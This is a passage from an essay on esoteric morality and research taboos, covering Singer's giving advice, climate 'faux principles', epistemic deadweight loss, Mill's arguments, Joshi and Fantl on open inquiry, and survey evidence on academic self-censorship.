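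In an exchange that Caplan reprinted on Bet On It, the podcaster Joe Walker asked Singer whether the 10 per cent figure was an example of esoteric morality, and invited him to wink if he meant the opposite of what he said. Singer declined to wink and said that the figure was an example, if it really does raise more than a higher one would. He said he was relying on Walker not to put this at the very start of the programme, and that he would tell anyone who questioned the figure that they should give more if they were prepared to. He also said that he hadn't endorsed 10 per cent in recent years. His book *The Life You Can Save* has a table in which the recommended share rises with income to a third, and he thinks the very wealthy should give more than that.

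This reasoning was never much of a secret. The Pomona handout also quotes Singer's *One World* (2002), which cites Sidgwick to defend advocating a less demanding standard if that would help the poor more. Asking people to give 10 per cent is also not a lie, since they should give at least that much. Singer would be lying if he told them that 10 per cent was all they owed while believing they owed more. Caplan says that in their debate Singer disavowed the view that everyone who keeps surplus wealth does wrong. The disavowal would be a lie only if Singer still held that view.

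Singer's word can't settle whether he concealed his principles. Someone who thought it right to conceal them would deny doing so, as would someone with nothing to conceal. A denial is therefore no evidence either way, like a British chancellor's routine denials of devaluation. Singer's admission is more informative, because he had little reason to make it up. But the same doubt applies to everything else he says about what people owe, even when he is sincere.

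Walker suggested that consequentialists would be trusted less as their numbers grew, because people would expect them to practise secrecy. Singer thought this was true of a mixed society, but not of one in which nearly everyone was a utilitarian. People there could trust a stranger to do the most good, and wouldn't mind if he missed an appointment because he was driving someone to hospital. But they would still have to rely on his judgement of what does the most good, and on his account of why he missed the appointment.

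### Secrecy about climate duties

Voiron and Puumala, in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism* (2025), apply Sidgwick's idea to a case where the public principle would be more demanding than the true one. Some philosophers think one person's emissions make no morally relevant difference to climate change. If they are right, a consequentialist can't object to a pleasant Sunday drive, although millions of such drives together do great harm. Voiron and Puumala leave open whether these philosophers are right, but argue that many people believe something similar, and that others who think their emissions matter still aren't moved to cut them.

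Voiron and Puumala suggest that consequentialists could respond in three ways. They could promote what the two call faux principles, for example by praising temperance as good in itself while valuing it only for the emissions it prevents. They could exaggerate the harm one person does. Or they could refrain from criticising other people's arguments for cutting emissions, even if they think these arguments are bad. The third option only withholds criticism, and it is the easiest to defend.

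Voiron and Puumala forbid deception about facts because they don't want to damage trust in science. Their example of exaggeration comes close to breaking this rule. They suggest telling people, in simplified, emotive terms, how much harm their emissions can be expected to cause. One estimate is that the average American causes the great suffering or death of two future people. Describing a tiny contribution to many harms as though it were the whole cause of two deaths misleads people about causes as well as duties.

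People who believe an exaggerated duty to cut their emissions may also give up something they value without helping anyone, if too few others do the same. Voiron and Puumala would therefore target only luxuries, such as long-haul holidays, and think the risk worth taking because so much is at stake. They cite an estimate that individual changes could cut the average French carbon footprint, 10.8 tonnes in 2017, by 2.8 tonnes. That is a useful amount, but less than a third of the reduction needed to reach two tonnes.

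Campaigners could instead truthfully say that everyone would be better off if most people cut their emissions, and ask for laws or taxes that make most people do so. This doesn't give anyone a reason to act alone, which the faux principles are meant to provide. But Voiron and Puumala agree that political change should come first where it works better.

They also admit that, on their view, a philosopher could urge everyone to fly less and then secretly fly to a distant island. The secrecy would matter a great deal, because the trip would discredit the advice if people found out. They count it as an advantage that nobody can tell a faux principle from a sincere one. But then people who sincerely value temperance for its own sake would also come under suspicion.

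Voiron and Puumala say that researchers should never practise esoteric morality in their work, because doing so would damage trust in research. But a consequentialist who shared this concern would have a reason to announce such a ban whether or not he meant to keep it.

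## What protected beliefs cost inquiry

Voiron and Puumala would keep esoteric morality out of research because researchers could lose the public's trust. Lies and taboos can also prevent discoveries by keeping researchers from looking for them. Nobody knows what these discoveries would have been, so hardly anyone complains about losing them, and people who defend a protected belief tend to leave them out when weighing its harms and benefits.

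*Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences* presents an invented conversation in which Carter has publicly said that a charity saved fewer puppies than it claimed. Quinn objects that donations will now fall and more puppies will drown. Carter replies that Quinn is ignoring other effects. For instance, donors who know the true figures could move their money to a charity that saves more puppies.

### The trades that a tax prevents

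Economists call a similar kind of hidden loss "deadweight loss." Suppose a customer would pay up to $30 for a haircut, and a barber would do it for $25 or more. If they settle on $27, the customer gains $3 and the barber $2. If the government then taxes every haircut $8, the customer would have to pay at least $33 to leave the barber with $25, so the haircut doesn't happen. The two of them lose the $5 they would have gained, and the government collects nothing.

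When a richer customer still gets a haircut, the government receives the $8 and can spend it, but nobody receives the $5. Economists call this kind of loss deadweight loss. INOMICS's *Deadweight Loss* defines it as the cost to society when a market can't reach its free equilibrium. In *Deadweight loss explained*, a post on the newsletter Slow Boring, Milan warns that people who ignore it can mistake a policy for a zero-sum trade-off.

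A taboo may stop inquiry that would have done more good than harm, even though arguments about taboos often look zero-sum too, with a scholar who wants to ask a question on one side and someone the question might hurt on the other. The knowledge lost this way is the taboo's epistemic deadweight loss, by analogy with the deadweight loss of a tax.

Suppose a country forbids anyone to ask whether torture works. Without this rule, its scholars would carry out 20 studies on or near the subject. Two would in effect be manuals for interrogators, each worth 2 units as knowledge but doing 10 units of harm. The other 18 would cover topics such as false confessions, memory under stress and the treatment of survivors. Each of these would be worth 1 unit and harm nobody.

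If the taboo stops all 20 studies, it prevents a net harm of 16 but loses benefits worth 18, so the country is worse off by 2. If scholars abandon only 10 of the harmless studies, the country is better off by 6. The gains and losses are equal when they abandon 16.

| Harmful studies stopped | Harmless studies stopped | Net harm prevented | Knowledge lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 18 | −2 |
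| 2 | 10 | 16 | 10 | +6 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | −2 |

The last row covers the possibility that a taboo deters the wrong people. A young psychologist who studies memory cares a great deal what university colleagues think, but someone who writes manuals for a security service may not.

These figures are invented, and larger harms would change the answer. If each manual did 50 units of harm, stopping all 20 studies would clearly be worthwhile. If the harm is moderate, though, the answer depends on how far people stay from the forbidden question.

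People will keep further away from a forbidden opinion if the rule against it is vague. A driver who knows that the limit is 50 can drive at 49, but one who knows only that the police fine people for going "too fast" may drive at 30. According to the programmer and essayist Paul Graham's *What You Can't Say*, any argument against Churchill's aggressive policy in 1940 was called "defeatist", and the label was meant to stop people from asking whether the argument was right. Huemer (2022), in *When to Suppress Speech*, counts the unintended chilling of related discussion among the main dangers of suppressing opinions. He would still let private organisations suppress lies about objective facts, which is a much narrower rule than one against offensive views.

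In one respect, a taboo is worse than a tax. An $8 tax stops only haircuts whose combined benefit to customer and barber is less than $8, so the most valuable trades survive. A scholar deciding whether to break a taboo weighs the penalty against her own reward, such as a publication or promotion, and largely ignores the benefit to everyone else. She may therefore give up a study that would save lives as readily as a trivial one.

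Counting abandoned studies one by one may also understate the loss. In *Worst case deadweight loss*, the economists Kremer and Snyder argue that the loss from a monopolist's high price can be tiny compared with the loss when nobody develops the product at all. An overpriced drug still helps the patients who can afford it. Similarly, when a scholar drops a study, the loss includes whatever others would have built on it.

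### How one falsehood needs others

In the Soviet Union, statistics threatened the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's false theory that plants pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives. Lysenko rejected the genetics of Gregor Mendel, who had found that certain crosses between peas produce two forms in a ratio of about three to one. In 1939 one of Lysenko's followers published experiments in which the ratio varied from one family of plants to another, and presented this as a refutation of Mendel. The next year the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov showed that the ratios varied about as much as would be expected by chance if Mendel was right.

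Lysenko answered that biologists had no interest in such calculations. To keep a false belief about heredity, he had to dismiss statistics, which agronomists also need to test whether a new seed or fertiliser works. In 1948 the Soviet authorities effectively banned Mendelian genetics. Many geneticists lost their posts, and the subject did not fully return to Soviet universities until the mid-1960s.

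If two true claims together imply that a protected belief is false, anyone who wants to keep the belief and stay consistent has to deny one of the two. But the denied claim has evidence of its own, so denying it conflicts with other truths, which they then have to explain away too. People can avoid this by refusing to think about how the claims are connected, but then they give up whatever they would have learned from the connection.

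A protected belief that is true doesn't need false beliefs to support it. But people who aren't allowed to examine a belief can't tell whether it is true, and they may reject inconvenient evidence either way.

Agreeing to avoid a subject can spare people from defending false claims, but only if both sides keep quiet. If people may argue that torture never works but not that it sometimes does, the audience is misled, not just uninformed. Silence also tends to spread to related subjects. For example, it is hard to discuss why an innocent man confessed without discussing what his interrogators did to him and whether they could have expected the truth.

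### What an expert's word is worth under a taboo

Suppose the protected belief is true, and torture never yields reliable information. Most people can't check this themselves, so they rely on experts. Let X be the forbidden claim that torture sometimes yields reliable information.

Suppose that, without a taboo, an expert denies X 90 per cent of the time if X is false and 20 per cent of the time if X is true, because experts make mistakes. With a taboo, the figures are 99 per cent and 85 per cent, since most experts who believe X now deny it. The strength of a denial as evidence is the chance of hearing it if X is false divided by the chance of hearing it if X is true. One expert's denial therefore multiplies the odds against X by 4.5 without the taboo, but only by about 1.16 with it.

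If five independent experts all call X false, the odds that it is false rise by a factor of about 1,845 without the taboo, and about 2.1 with it. A listener who started out 50 per cent sure that X was false would end up more than 99.9 per cent sure without the taboo, and 68 per cent sure with it. About 50 frightened experts would provide as much evidence as five candid ones, but only if they were independent, which is unlikely if they all fear the same colleagues.

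The taboo has therefore made a true belief harder to justify. People who know about the taboo have good reason to discount what the experts say. People who don't know about it will treat the five denials as overwhelming evidence that X is false, and would be just as confident if X were true. In *Why It's OK to Speak Your Mind*, the philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi says outsiders can easily make this mistake through no fault of their own, because they can't see the pressure inside a profession.

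The evidence that experts rely on may also be biased. Joshi quotes a 1994 article by the economist Glenn Loury, who argued that if researchers scrutinise a study harder whenever its conclusions are unpopular, they introduce a bias towards finding what the community is looking for. More mistakes then survive in welcome studies than in unwelcome ones. Even an expert who reads the literature carefully and reports it honestly would pass on the bias.

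Dissent becomes more informative under a taboo. With the figures above, an expert who declines to call X false multiplies the odds in favour of X by 8 without the taboo and by 15 with it. Under the taboo, one such expert would outweigh four colleagues who repeat the approved view, and so could shake people's confidence in a true belief. But this depends on why experts dissent. If one expert in 20 refused to call X false whatever the evidence, the 15 would fall to a little over 3. Joshi likewise doubts that pure contrarians do society much good, because most groups are right about most things and nobody can learn much from a person who always disagrees.

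It is less clear whether a lone dissenter encourages others to speak. Joshi thinks even one can make a large difference, and cites Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s. People in them often agreed with a group's plainly wrong answer about the length of a line, but did so much less when one other person gave the right answer. Econlib's *Preference Falsification, Marginal Cost, and Cancel Culture* gives a reason for doubt. If 90 per cent of people privately reject a claim but think that 90 per cent accept it, someone who openly rejects it will look like one of the 10 per cent they already expect to disagree. Asch's subjects could see the lines for themselves, but people who can only guess at their neighbours' opinions will probably need to hear from more than one dissenter.

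### Mill's four arguments

Mill made a similar point about the most successful science of his day. If nobody had been free to question Newton's physics, he wrote, people could not have been as sure of it as they were. The second chapter of *On Liberty* gives four arguments against silencing an opinion:

1. The opinion may be true. Anyone who denies this assumes that they are infallible.
2. The opinion may be false but contain some truth. The accepted view is rarely the whole truth, and people can find the missing part only by hearing the other side.
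3. Even if the accepted view is the whole truth, people who never hear anyone contest it will hold it as a prejudice, with little understanding of the reasons for it.
4. The meaning of the accepted view may fade, until people recite it without letting it affect how they live.

Critics have mostly attacked the argument about infallibility. The judge James Fitzjames Stephen objected in 1874 that a government can suppress an opinion because it is harmful, without judging whether it is true. Mill had already answered this objection by remarking that usefulness is itself disputable. Joshi, in *The Censor's Burden*, adds that a belief's usefulness can change. A myth that helps a country through a war may do damage in peacetime, so somebody has to keep checking whether it still helps.

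The philosopher David Lewis imagined an inquisitor who takes Mill's advice. He debates the heretics openly and at length, remains unconvinced, and burns them. He seems to have earned his confidence and the right to act on it. Joshi answers that this confidence doesn't stay justified. Someone who sees rain through the window and then spends three hours in the basement no longer has good reason to think it is raining. Newton's laws don't change like the weather, but the chance that somebody would have found evidence against them grows with time. If censors had protected Newton's theory starting in 1859, when *On Liberty* came out, their evidence for it would have been excellent that year. By 1920 it would have been much weaker, because Einstein could not have published.

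Astronomy illustrates Mill's second argument. In the early nineteenth century Uranus kept straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted, which looked like evidence against the theory. Two mathematicians worked out that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. If astronomers had hushed up the discrepancy to protect Newton's theory, they would have protected a good theory but missed a planet. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and some astronomers looked for another planet to explain it. There was none, and the discrepancy turned out to be real evidence against Newton's theory, though nobody could have known in advance that this anomaly counted against the theory and the earlier one did not.

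The third and fourth arguments are about what happens in people's minds, and are harder to assess. Mill called doctrines that people hold without feeling their force "dead beliefs". His example was the Christians of his day, who professed that the poor are blessed but lived by the customs of their own class. This is a fair observation, but it isn't obvious that debate would have revived the belief. Nor does every unchallenged belief die. Few people have ever heard anyone argue for cannibalism, yet they sincerely oppose it. And anyone is free to dispute that the Earth is round, but most people who accept it would struggle to prove it.

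Mill also cared about discussion because he cared about people's freedom to live in their own way. The philosopher Philip Kitcher appeals to that same freedom to argue against some kinds of research.

### Silence and the shared stock of evidence

Joshi's book is about self-censorship, whereas Mill worried mainly about people who silence others. Joshi calls the facts, ideas and points of view alive in a community its epistemic commons. Everyone depends on it, since hardly anyone can personally check more than a fraction of what they believe. He compares it to the oceans, which are harmed when each fisherman takes a little too much.

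His main example is a dam with three engineers. The community depends on the dam and doesn't welcome doubts about it. All three know that its materials are good and its structure is sound. One also knows that rainfall upstream has been unusually high, another that the spillway has defects, and the third that the outlet pipe has been poorly maintained. Each problem alone is too small to outweigh the good materials and sound structure, but together they mean that the dam will break.

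In Joshi's example, each engineer reasons that the dam will probably hold, so mentioning the worry would only earn disapproval. They all keep quiet, and the dam breaks. None of them was stupid or even selfish. Their own houses are below the dam, and any of them would have spoken up on learning what the others knew.

He thinks something similar explains why people's political opinions come in packages. Alice has good evidence against her party's view of crime, Bob against its view of the minimum wage, and Claire against its view of abortion. Each thinks the party is right about everything else and that criticism would only help its opponents. So all three keep quiet, and the party seems right about everything.

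Joshi cites the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station as a real case of suppressed information. Tests in 1983 on a Lithuanian reactor of the same type had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly raise its power. The operators at Chernobyl did not know this when they pressed the shutdown button. The silence came mostly from official secrecy, but the missing fact had the same effect as the one about the spillway.

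The comparison with overfishing is loose, because a person who keeps quiet takes nothing out of the shared stock. The harm comes from one-sided silence. If the engineers had also kept quiet about the good materials, the community would have known that it knew little. Joshi also goes too far when he claims that a group under such pressure can be right only by luck. Groups often start to punish doubt because the evidence has already settled a question, and a belief that began that way is more likely to be true than one chosen at random. His argument about decaying confidence is more careful, because in it he allows that the group had good reasons at the start.

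Joshi concludes that people have a duty to share their evidence. Someone who never does is a free rider, like a roommate who enjoys a clean kitchen but never washes up. People can still choose which issues to speak up about, and they needn't speak when doing so would harm them too much. He expects most from tenured professors, who are hard to fire, and thinks the first article in defence of a neglected view is worth far more than the thousandth against it.

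*Taboo Truth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the opposite advice. It accepts that noble lies may harm society as a whole, but argues that going along with one usually does an individual very little harm, so anyone who discovers a forbidden truth should often pretend to believe the lie. This is sound advice for the individual, but when many people follow it, the lie goes unchallenged and society bears the harm. One reader commented that it is hard to understand an idea well without discussing it with people who disagree. Silence also hurts dissenters who are wrong, because someone who privately holds a false and forbidden belief never hears the argument that would have corrected it.

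### Refusing to reopen settled questions

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or attempts to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. People kept sending these in, and checking them took time the academicians needed for other work. Mathematicians did not prove that squaring the circle was impossible until 1882, but the Academy was right not to wait, because reconsidering every settled question whenever somebody asked would leave little time for anything else.

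Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, goes further than saving time. He argues that people sometimes shouldn't consider an argument with an open mind even if they have time to spare and can't find anything wrong with it. By an open mind he means a willingness to become less confident if, after some time with the argument, every step seems convincing and no flaw turns up. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, sets out the reasoning in three steps:

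1. A person can know that something is true despite meeting an argument against it that they can't fault. Zeno's ancient arguments that nothing moves are hard to fault, but everyone still knows that things move.
2. People should act on what they know. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink from it.
3. If an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to let it change one's confidence.

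On Fantl's view, someone who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy also knows that any argument against this is misleading, and should ignore it. Fantl means this to cover disputed matters such as vaccines, climate change and the existence of God.

He explains well why failing to find a flaw in an argument may prove little. A person who knows no statistics and can't fault a statistical argument for telepathy has learned hardly anything about telepathy, because they probably couldn't have found a flaw if there was one. If they understand their reasons for doubting telepathy well, they can sensibly keep their doubts.

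Fantl also thinks debating an argument can make matters worse. In 2002 NASA cancelled a planned book rebutting claims that the moon landings were faked, because its head feared a reply would lend them credibility. Fantl discusses a 2010 study by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, in which conservatives who read a correction became more likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. He admits that the evidence is mixed. After President Obama published his full birth certificate in 2011, the share of Americans who were sure he was born in the United States rose from 38 to 47 per cent within a month. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter found almost no sign that corrections backfire in later experiments on 52 topics with more than 10,000 people, so fear of backfiring is now a weak reason to refuse to answer someone.

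The obvious objection to the rest of Fantl's case is that people often think they know things that aren't true. Joshi argues that knowing something doesn't entitle a person to block future evidence about it. If I know that we are meeting at a certain restaurant tonight, I can set off for it, but I shouldn't turn off my phone, because you might send a message to change the plan. Fantl concedes that his advice is complete only for someone who can work out whether they know something, and that his book offers little help with this. Someone convinced that Oswald had accomplices could follow the same advice and ignore the evidence that he acted alone.

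Their disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Fantl is advising individuals about what to pay attention to. He doesn't object to living in an echo chamber where everyone agrees that the Earth is round, but he accepts that organisations such as Facebook may have a duty to let their users see arguments from all sides. Someone can refuse to read a pamphlet about Oswald without punishing its author or anyone who wants to read it.

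Fantl's advice works best where there is no taboo. People can safely ignore an argument largely because others were free to make it and competent people were free to answer it. Most people who know that vaccines are safe, for example, know it because experts have told them so, which is excellent evidence when the experts are candid. If those experts would lose their jobs for saying anything else, their agreement would be much weaker evidence, and a listener who ignored the counterarguments could no longer be confident of knowing that they were misleading.

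The Paris Academy needed that protection itself. In 1772 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues examined a stone that villagers at Lucé had seen fall from the sky, and reported to the Academy that it was an ordinary rock struck by lightning. Educated people generally took such stories for peasant superstition. But nobody punished those who collected the stones, and in 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni published a book arguing that they came from space. When thousands of stones fell near the town of L'Aigle in 1803, the French government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. He interviewed witnesses, mapped where the stones had landed, and convinced most of his colleagues that stones did fall from the sky.

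## Evidence on self-censorship among researchers

Whether a taboo does more harm than it prevents depends partly on how much inquiry it stops. In recent years psychologists, economists and campaigners have tried to measure how often researchers censor themselves, mostly by asking them.

Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, define scientific censorship as action meant to keep particular scientific ideas from an audience for reasons other than low scientific quality. Under this definition, an editor who rejects a paper because its sample is too small isn't censoring it, but an editor who uses the small sample as an excuse to reject a conclusion they dislike is, even if the two rejection letters are identical.

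Hard censorship occurs when an authority, such as a government, university or journal, uses its power to stop an idea from spreading. For example, a journal might retract a sound paper because people are angry about it. Soft censorship works through social punishment or the threat of it, such as ostracism, public shaming or a blocked promotion. Researchers who expect either kind may censor themselves.

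Clark and her 38 co-authors argue that the people who censor research are often scientists, and that kind motives are common among them. A head of department may steer a young colleague away from a topic to protect her career, and a reviewer may reject a paper because he fears how racists would use it. Other censors want to protect their own reputation, look virtuous or punish an author.

### Attempts to punish scholars

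The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American group that campaigns for free speech, keeps a database of attempts to punish academics. Between 2000 and June 2023 it recorded attempts to punish 486 scholars for their teaching or research. Comments about race provoked the most attempts. Undergraduates started more of them than any other group, but other scholars, graduate students and administrators were also among the five most active groups. In 64 cases scholars targeted a peer over scholarship, and nearly all of these cases involved concerns about harm.

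This is weak evidence about motives, because someone who wanted to ruin a rival would hardly say so in a public petition and would probably talk about harm too. It is better evidence that scholars do try to punish each other, though not that they do it often. The 486 cases average about 20 a year, in a country with roughly half a million full-time academics. However, FIRE can record only the cases it hears about, and its count leaves out scholars who drop a risky topic in advance.

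### What professors say about themselves

FIRE also surveyed 1,491 academics at four-year American colleges in the summer of 2022. According to Clark and her co-authors, 34 per cent said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25 per cent said they were very or extremely likely to self-censor in academic publications. About 91 per cent said they were at least somewhat likely to self-censor in at least one setting, whether in publications, meetings, talks or online.

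The last figure is the least informative, because it includes academics who hesitate to post about subjects unrelated to their research, such as a chemist posting about an election. The 25 per cent is more relevant to what readers of journals learn. The 34 per cent needs some care, because FIRE's summary describes it as the share who often feel unable to express an opinion because of how others would react, and doesn't mention pressure from peers. Both figures may be right, since they measure different things. Far fewer academics, 4 per cent, reported being disciplined or threatened with discipline over their research, talks or academic publications.

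The sample is a bigger problem. FIRE drew about 92,700 names from two lists, and the response rates were 2.2 and 1.6 per cent, so the 34 per cent amounts to about 500 people. FIRE weighted the answers to match the age, sex, race and rank of American professors, but weighting can't correct for people who replied because they already felt silenced. Inside Higher Ed reported that FIRE conceded that naming itself in the invitation may have attracted moderates and conservatives, who reported more fear. But fear can also keep people from replying. One professor told FIRE in a later survey that it took two weeks to find the courage to fill in the form.

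Nathan Honeycutt and Sean Stevens, who helped write FIRE's report, also co-wrote the 2023 article, which has 39 authors, including Joshi, Pinker, Tetlock and Loury. Most of these people had taken a side before they looked at the figures, although according to the article they disagree about where to draw the line on inquiry.

A survey by less partisan sponsors also found evidence of self-censorship. The American Association of Colleges and Universities ran it in the winter of 2023–24 with the main professors' association and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. In the resulting report, *Academic Freedom and Civil Discourse in Higher Education*, 14 per cent of academics said they had often or occasionally faced restrictions on the topics they investigated or the conclusions they presented. Just over half said they had at least occasionally altered the wording of their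 writing for fear of controversy.

Changing a word is a much smaller loss than dropping a study, which also weakens the most quoted comparison in the field. *Silence in the Classroom* (Honeycutt, 2024) reports that 35 per cent of 6,269 academics had recently toned down their writing for fear of controversy, compared with 9 per cent of social scientists who answered the same question in 1955, near the end of the McCarthy era. The earlier survey covered only social scientists, and interviewers questioned them in person, which may have made them less willing to admit to being timid. They described 104 cases in which a colleague had been fired or forced to resign for political or religious reasons, whereas a professor today may tone down a sentence only to avoid criticism on social media. In Honeycutt's survey, 85 per cent of respondents said that their administration never pressured them to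 avoid controversial research.

### Ten taboo conclusions in psychology

Clark and colleagues tried to find out which views psychologists keep quiet about, something the general surveys don't show. In 2021 they interviewed 41 scholars about which conclusions were taboo in the field and used the answers to write ten statements. They then emailed 4,603 professors at leading American universities, and 470 answered.

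*Self-censorship, controversy and taboo in psychological science* (Young, 2024) lists all ten statements. One is that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives, and another is that transgender identity is sometimes the product of social influence. Others concern the causes of racial differences in crime rates and test scores, and whether diverse workplaces often perform worse. The professors disagreed with one another about every statement, and the average response to six of the ten was close to the midpoint.

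This disagreement doesn't show that any of the statements is true, or even that the evidence is evenly balanced. Young points out that nobody can know how well the professors knew the research on each topic. A memory specialist may have no better grounds for a view about crime than a newspaper reader has.

More importantly, professors who were more confident that a taboo conclusion was true also reported more self-censorship. A conference audience would therefore hear fewer people defend these conclusions than believe them. This is some evidence for the assumption, in the earlier calculation about five frightened experts, that a taboo silences mainly one side. Professors might also keep quiet about subjects they know little about, but that wouldn't explain why believers kept quiet more than disbelievers.

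The professors most feared ostracism, attacks on social media and name-calling. Tenured professors reported as much self-censorship and fear as untenured ones, including fear of being fired. That is discouraging for Joshi, who expects most from tenured professors. Honeycutt did find more self-censorship among academics without tenure, so job security may help somewhat, but it doesn't protect anyone from being disliked.

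Most of the 470 professors opposed suppressing research on moral grounds and felt contempt for colleagues who petition for retractions on those grounds. Clark told Times Higher Education (*Psychologists self-censoring 'taboo' beliefs, survey finds*, 2024) that a vocal minority had apparently intimidated the majority into silence. The answers fit that explanation, but only about one professor in ten replied, and those who sign petitions may have ignored a survey about taboos, in which case the minority is larger than it looks. When asked whether researchers should be able to study anything they like without risk of their institution punishing them for their conclusions, 52 per cent said yes and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Younger, more left-leaning and female professors were generally more opposed to controversial scholarship.

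Dolan (2024) writes in *Psychology professors often self-censor on controversial topics, study finds* that respondents may have disguised their views even though the survey was anonymous. If so, the survey would understate how many people hold taboo beliefs, and perhaps how many would like them suppressed.

### How a filter can reverse the evidence

One-sided silence affects journals as well as conferences. A diagram in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* shows pieces of evidence as stars, green if they support a claim X and red if they count against it. All the stars have equal weight, and most are red. Censorship keeps many red stars from being published, so a journal reader sees mostly green ones and concludes that X is true.

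Even mild filtering can reverse the apparent balance of evidence. Suppose X is the welcome conclusion, and researchers carry out 30 equally good studies, of which 10 support X and 20 count against it. All 10 supporting studies are published. A quarter of the remaining unwelcome studies drop out at each of three stages, because some authors don't write up the result, some reviewers find extra faults, and some editors decide the paper isn't a good fit. That leaves 15 after the first stage, about 11 after the second and about 8 after the third. Readers find 10 studies for X and 8 against, although the evidence was two to one against it.

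Each person in this example let through three-quarters of the unwelcome work and could honestly deny having suppressed the truth. Readers could correct for the drop-out rate if they knew it, but nobody publishes it. The stars and the 30 studies are imaginary. They show how a literature could mislead its readers, but nobody has established how often this happens.

### Telling censorship from rejection

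Every researcher has papers rejected, often deservedly. Reviewers judge novelty, interest and quality partly by taste, so they can nearly always find a respectable reason to reject a paper they dislike, sometimes without noticing that they dislike it. For the same reason, an author whose paper is bad can sincerely believe it was censored. Clark and her co-authors cite several scientists who say they were censored for challenging mainstream views about Covid-19. *Racism and censorship in the editorial and peer review process* describes ten cases in which scholars who study racism believe that bias affected how editors and reviewers treated their work. An outsider can't settle any of these cases from the rejection letters alone.

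In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney published an experiment in which 75 reviewers judged papers that described identical methods but reported different results. Reviewers were much harsher when the results contradicted their own theoretical views. In 1985 Stephen Ceci and two colleagues reported that university ethics boards had been more likely to reject a proposal to study discrimination against white men than an otherwise identical proposal about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but didn't apply them consistently.

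These experiments are decades old, and neither dealt with the topics that frighten psychologists now. Clark and her co-authors want researchers to use the same approach on a large scale, by sending journals papers with identical methods and opposite findings. Such an audit could show that a journal has a double standard, but not whether it had treated a particular author unfairly.

In *Censorship or inclusion?*, Darlow and Gray (2024), two health researchers in New Zealand, criticised the 2023 article for citing a survey of New Zealand academics that had a very low response rate. They also argued that the proposed reforms do not address the problems that make people worry about harm, and that communities should take an active part in research about them. In *Reply to Darlow and Gray*, Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues (2024) conceded that the survey may overstate or understate self-censorship.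 They answered that audits would also expose discrimination against minorities, and that involving a community may not stop people from suppressing findings. They gave the example of Roland Fryer, a Black economist from a poor community who found no racial difference in police shootings. Fryer has said that colleagues took him aside and told him, "Don't publish this. You'll ruin your career."

The low response rate is a serious fault, and FIRE's survey shares it. But Fryer's story is a good example of colleagues who apparently meant well and would have kept a finding from the public. The sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, one of the article's co-authors, wrote on a personal website that the critic had "modeled the very phenomenon" by justifying censorship on prosocial grounds. But if disagreeing with the article counts as evidence for it, no criticism could count against it.

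### Pressure from governments

In 2023 Clark and her co-authors wrote that government censorship of science is rare in liberal democracies. American politicians had already shown that they could silence researchers without formal censorship. In 2003 a congressional staff member accidentally sent the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, a list of more than 250 grants, many of them for studies of sexual behaviour and drug use. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled the list. The agency reviewed the grants, defended them all and withdrew none.

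For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) surveyed the 162 researchers whose grants had come under attack, and 82 replied. Half said they now removed words such as "gay" or "AIDS" from the titles and abstracts of their applications. One said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". About a quarter went further. Some reframed their studies to avoid stigmatised groups, and 17 per cent of the sample dropped or didn't renew projects they thought politically hopeless. Four changed jobs. About 10 per cent said the attack had strengthened their commitment, but even they censored themselves. This survey is more trustworthy than the larger ones because Kempner knew who had been targeted and half of them replied.

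By late 2025, 21 American states had passed laws that restrict how colleges teach subjects such as race and gender. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026) reports a survey of 4,003 researchers that autumn. In states with such laws, 29 per cent said they had avoided research topics because of state law or policy, although the laws mostly concern teaching. Nationally, the figure was 20 per cent, so some researchers in other states must have said the same, unless more than two-thirds of the sample worked in the 21 states. Perhaps the laws also worry researchers in states without them, or perhaps some respondents answered yes in protest. The response rate was about 3 per cent, so this survey has the same weakness as FIRE's, though the pressure it reports comes from the other political side.

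In early 2025 newspapers reported that federal agencies were screening grants for words that included "women", "diversity" and "climate crisis". In a survey of American academic scientists by SciOPS, a research panel at Arizona State University, 55 per cent said they had edited keywords. The team's own account, republished by Techdirt as *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, gives the sample size as 280.

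*Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) examines what economists write instead of what they say about themselves. It uses 28,081 economics working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. Economists post these before journals review them, so the papers show what they chose to write without an editor's influence. The study compares papers from American universities that depend heavily on federal research money with papers from those that depend on it less. If the government's list frightened economists, papers from the heavily dependent universities should have changed more.

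Many flagged words have innocent meanings in economics, where "equity" can mean shares, so a language model picked out the papers whose abstracts used them to discuss gender, race or the environment. From 2025 the share of such papers fell by 2.5 percentage points at the dependent universities, relative to the others. That is a sizeable fall, since such papers made up about 11 per cent of the total. The fall didn't depend on whether a paper acknowledged federal funding, and economics gets little federal money, so fear explains it better than cancelled grants do. Senior economists reacted about as much as junior ones.

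The result is fairly fragile. A fall that large would appear by chance about one time in twenty. When Rohner and colleagues classified economists by their own university instead of by where most of a paper's authors worked, the fall shrank to 1.2 points and could easily have been chance. A simple count of abstracts with any flagged word, whatever its meaning, showed no fall. They measured only a change, so they can't tell how much economists censored themselves before 2025, or in which direction.

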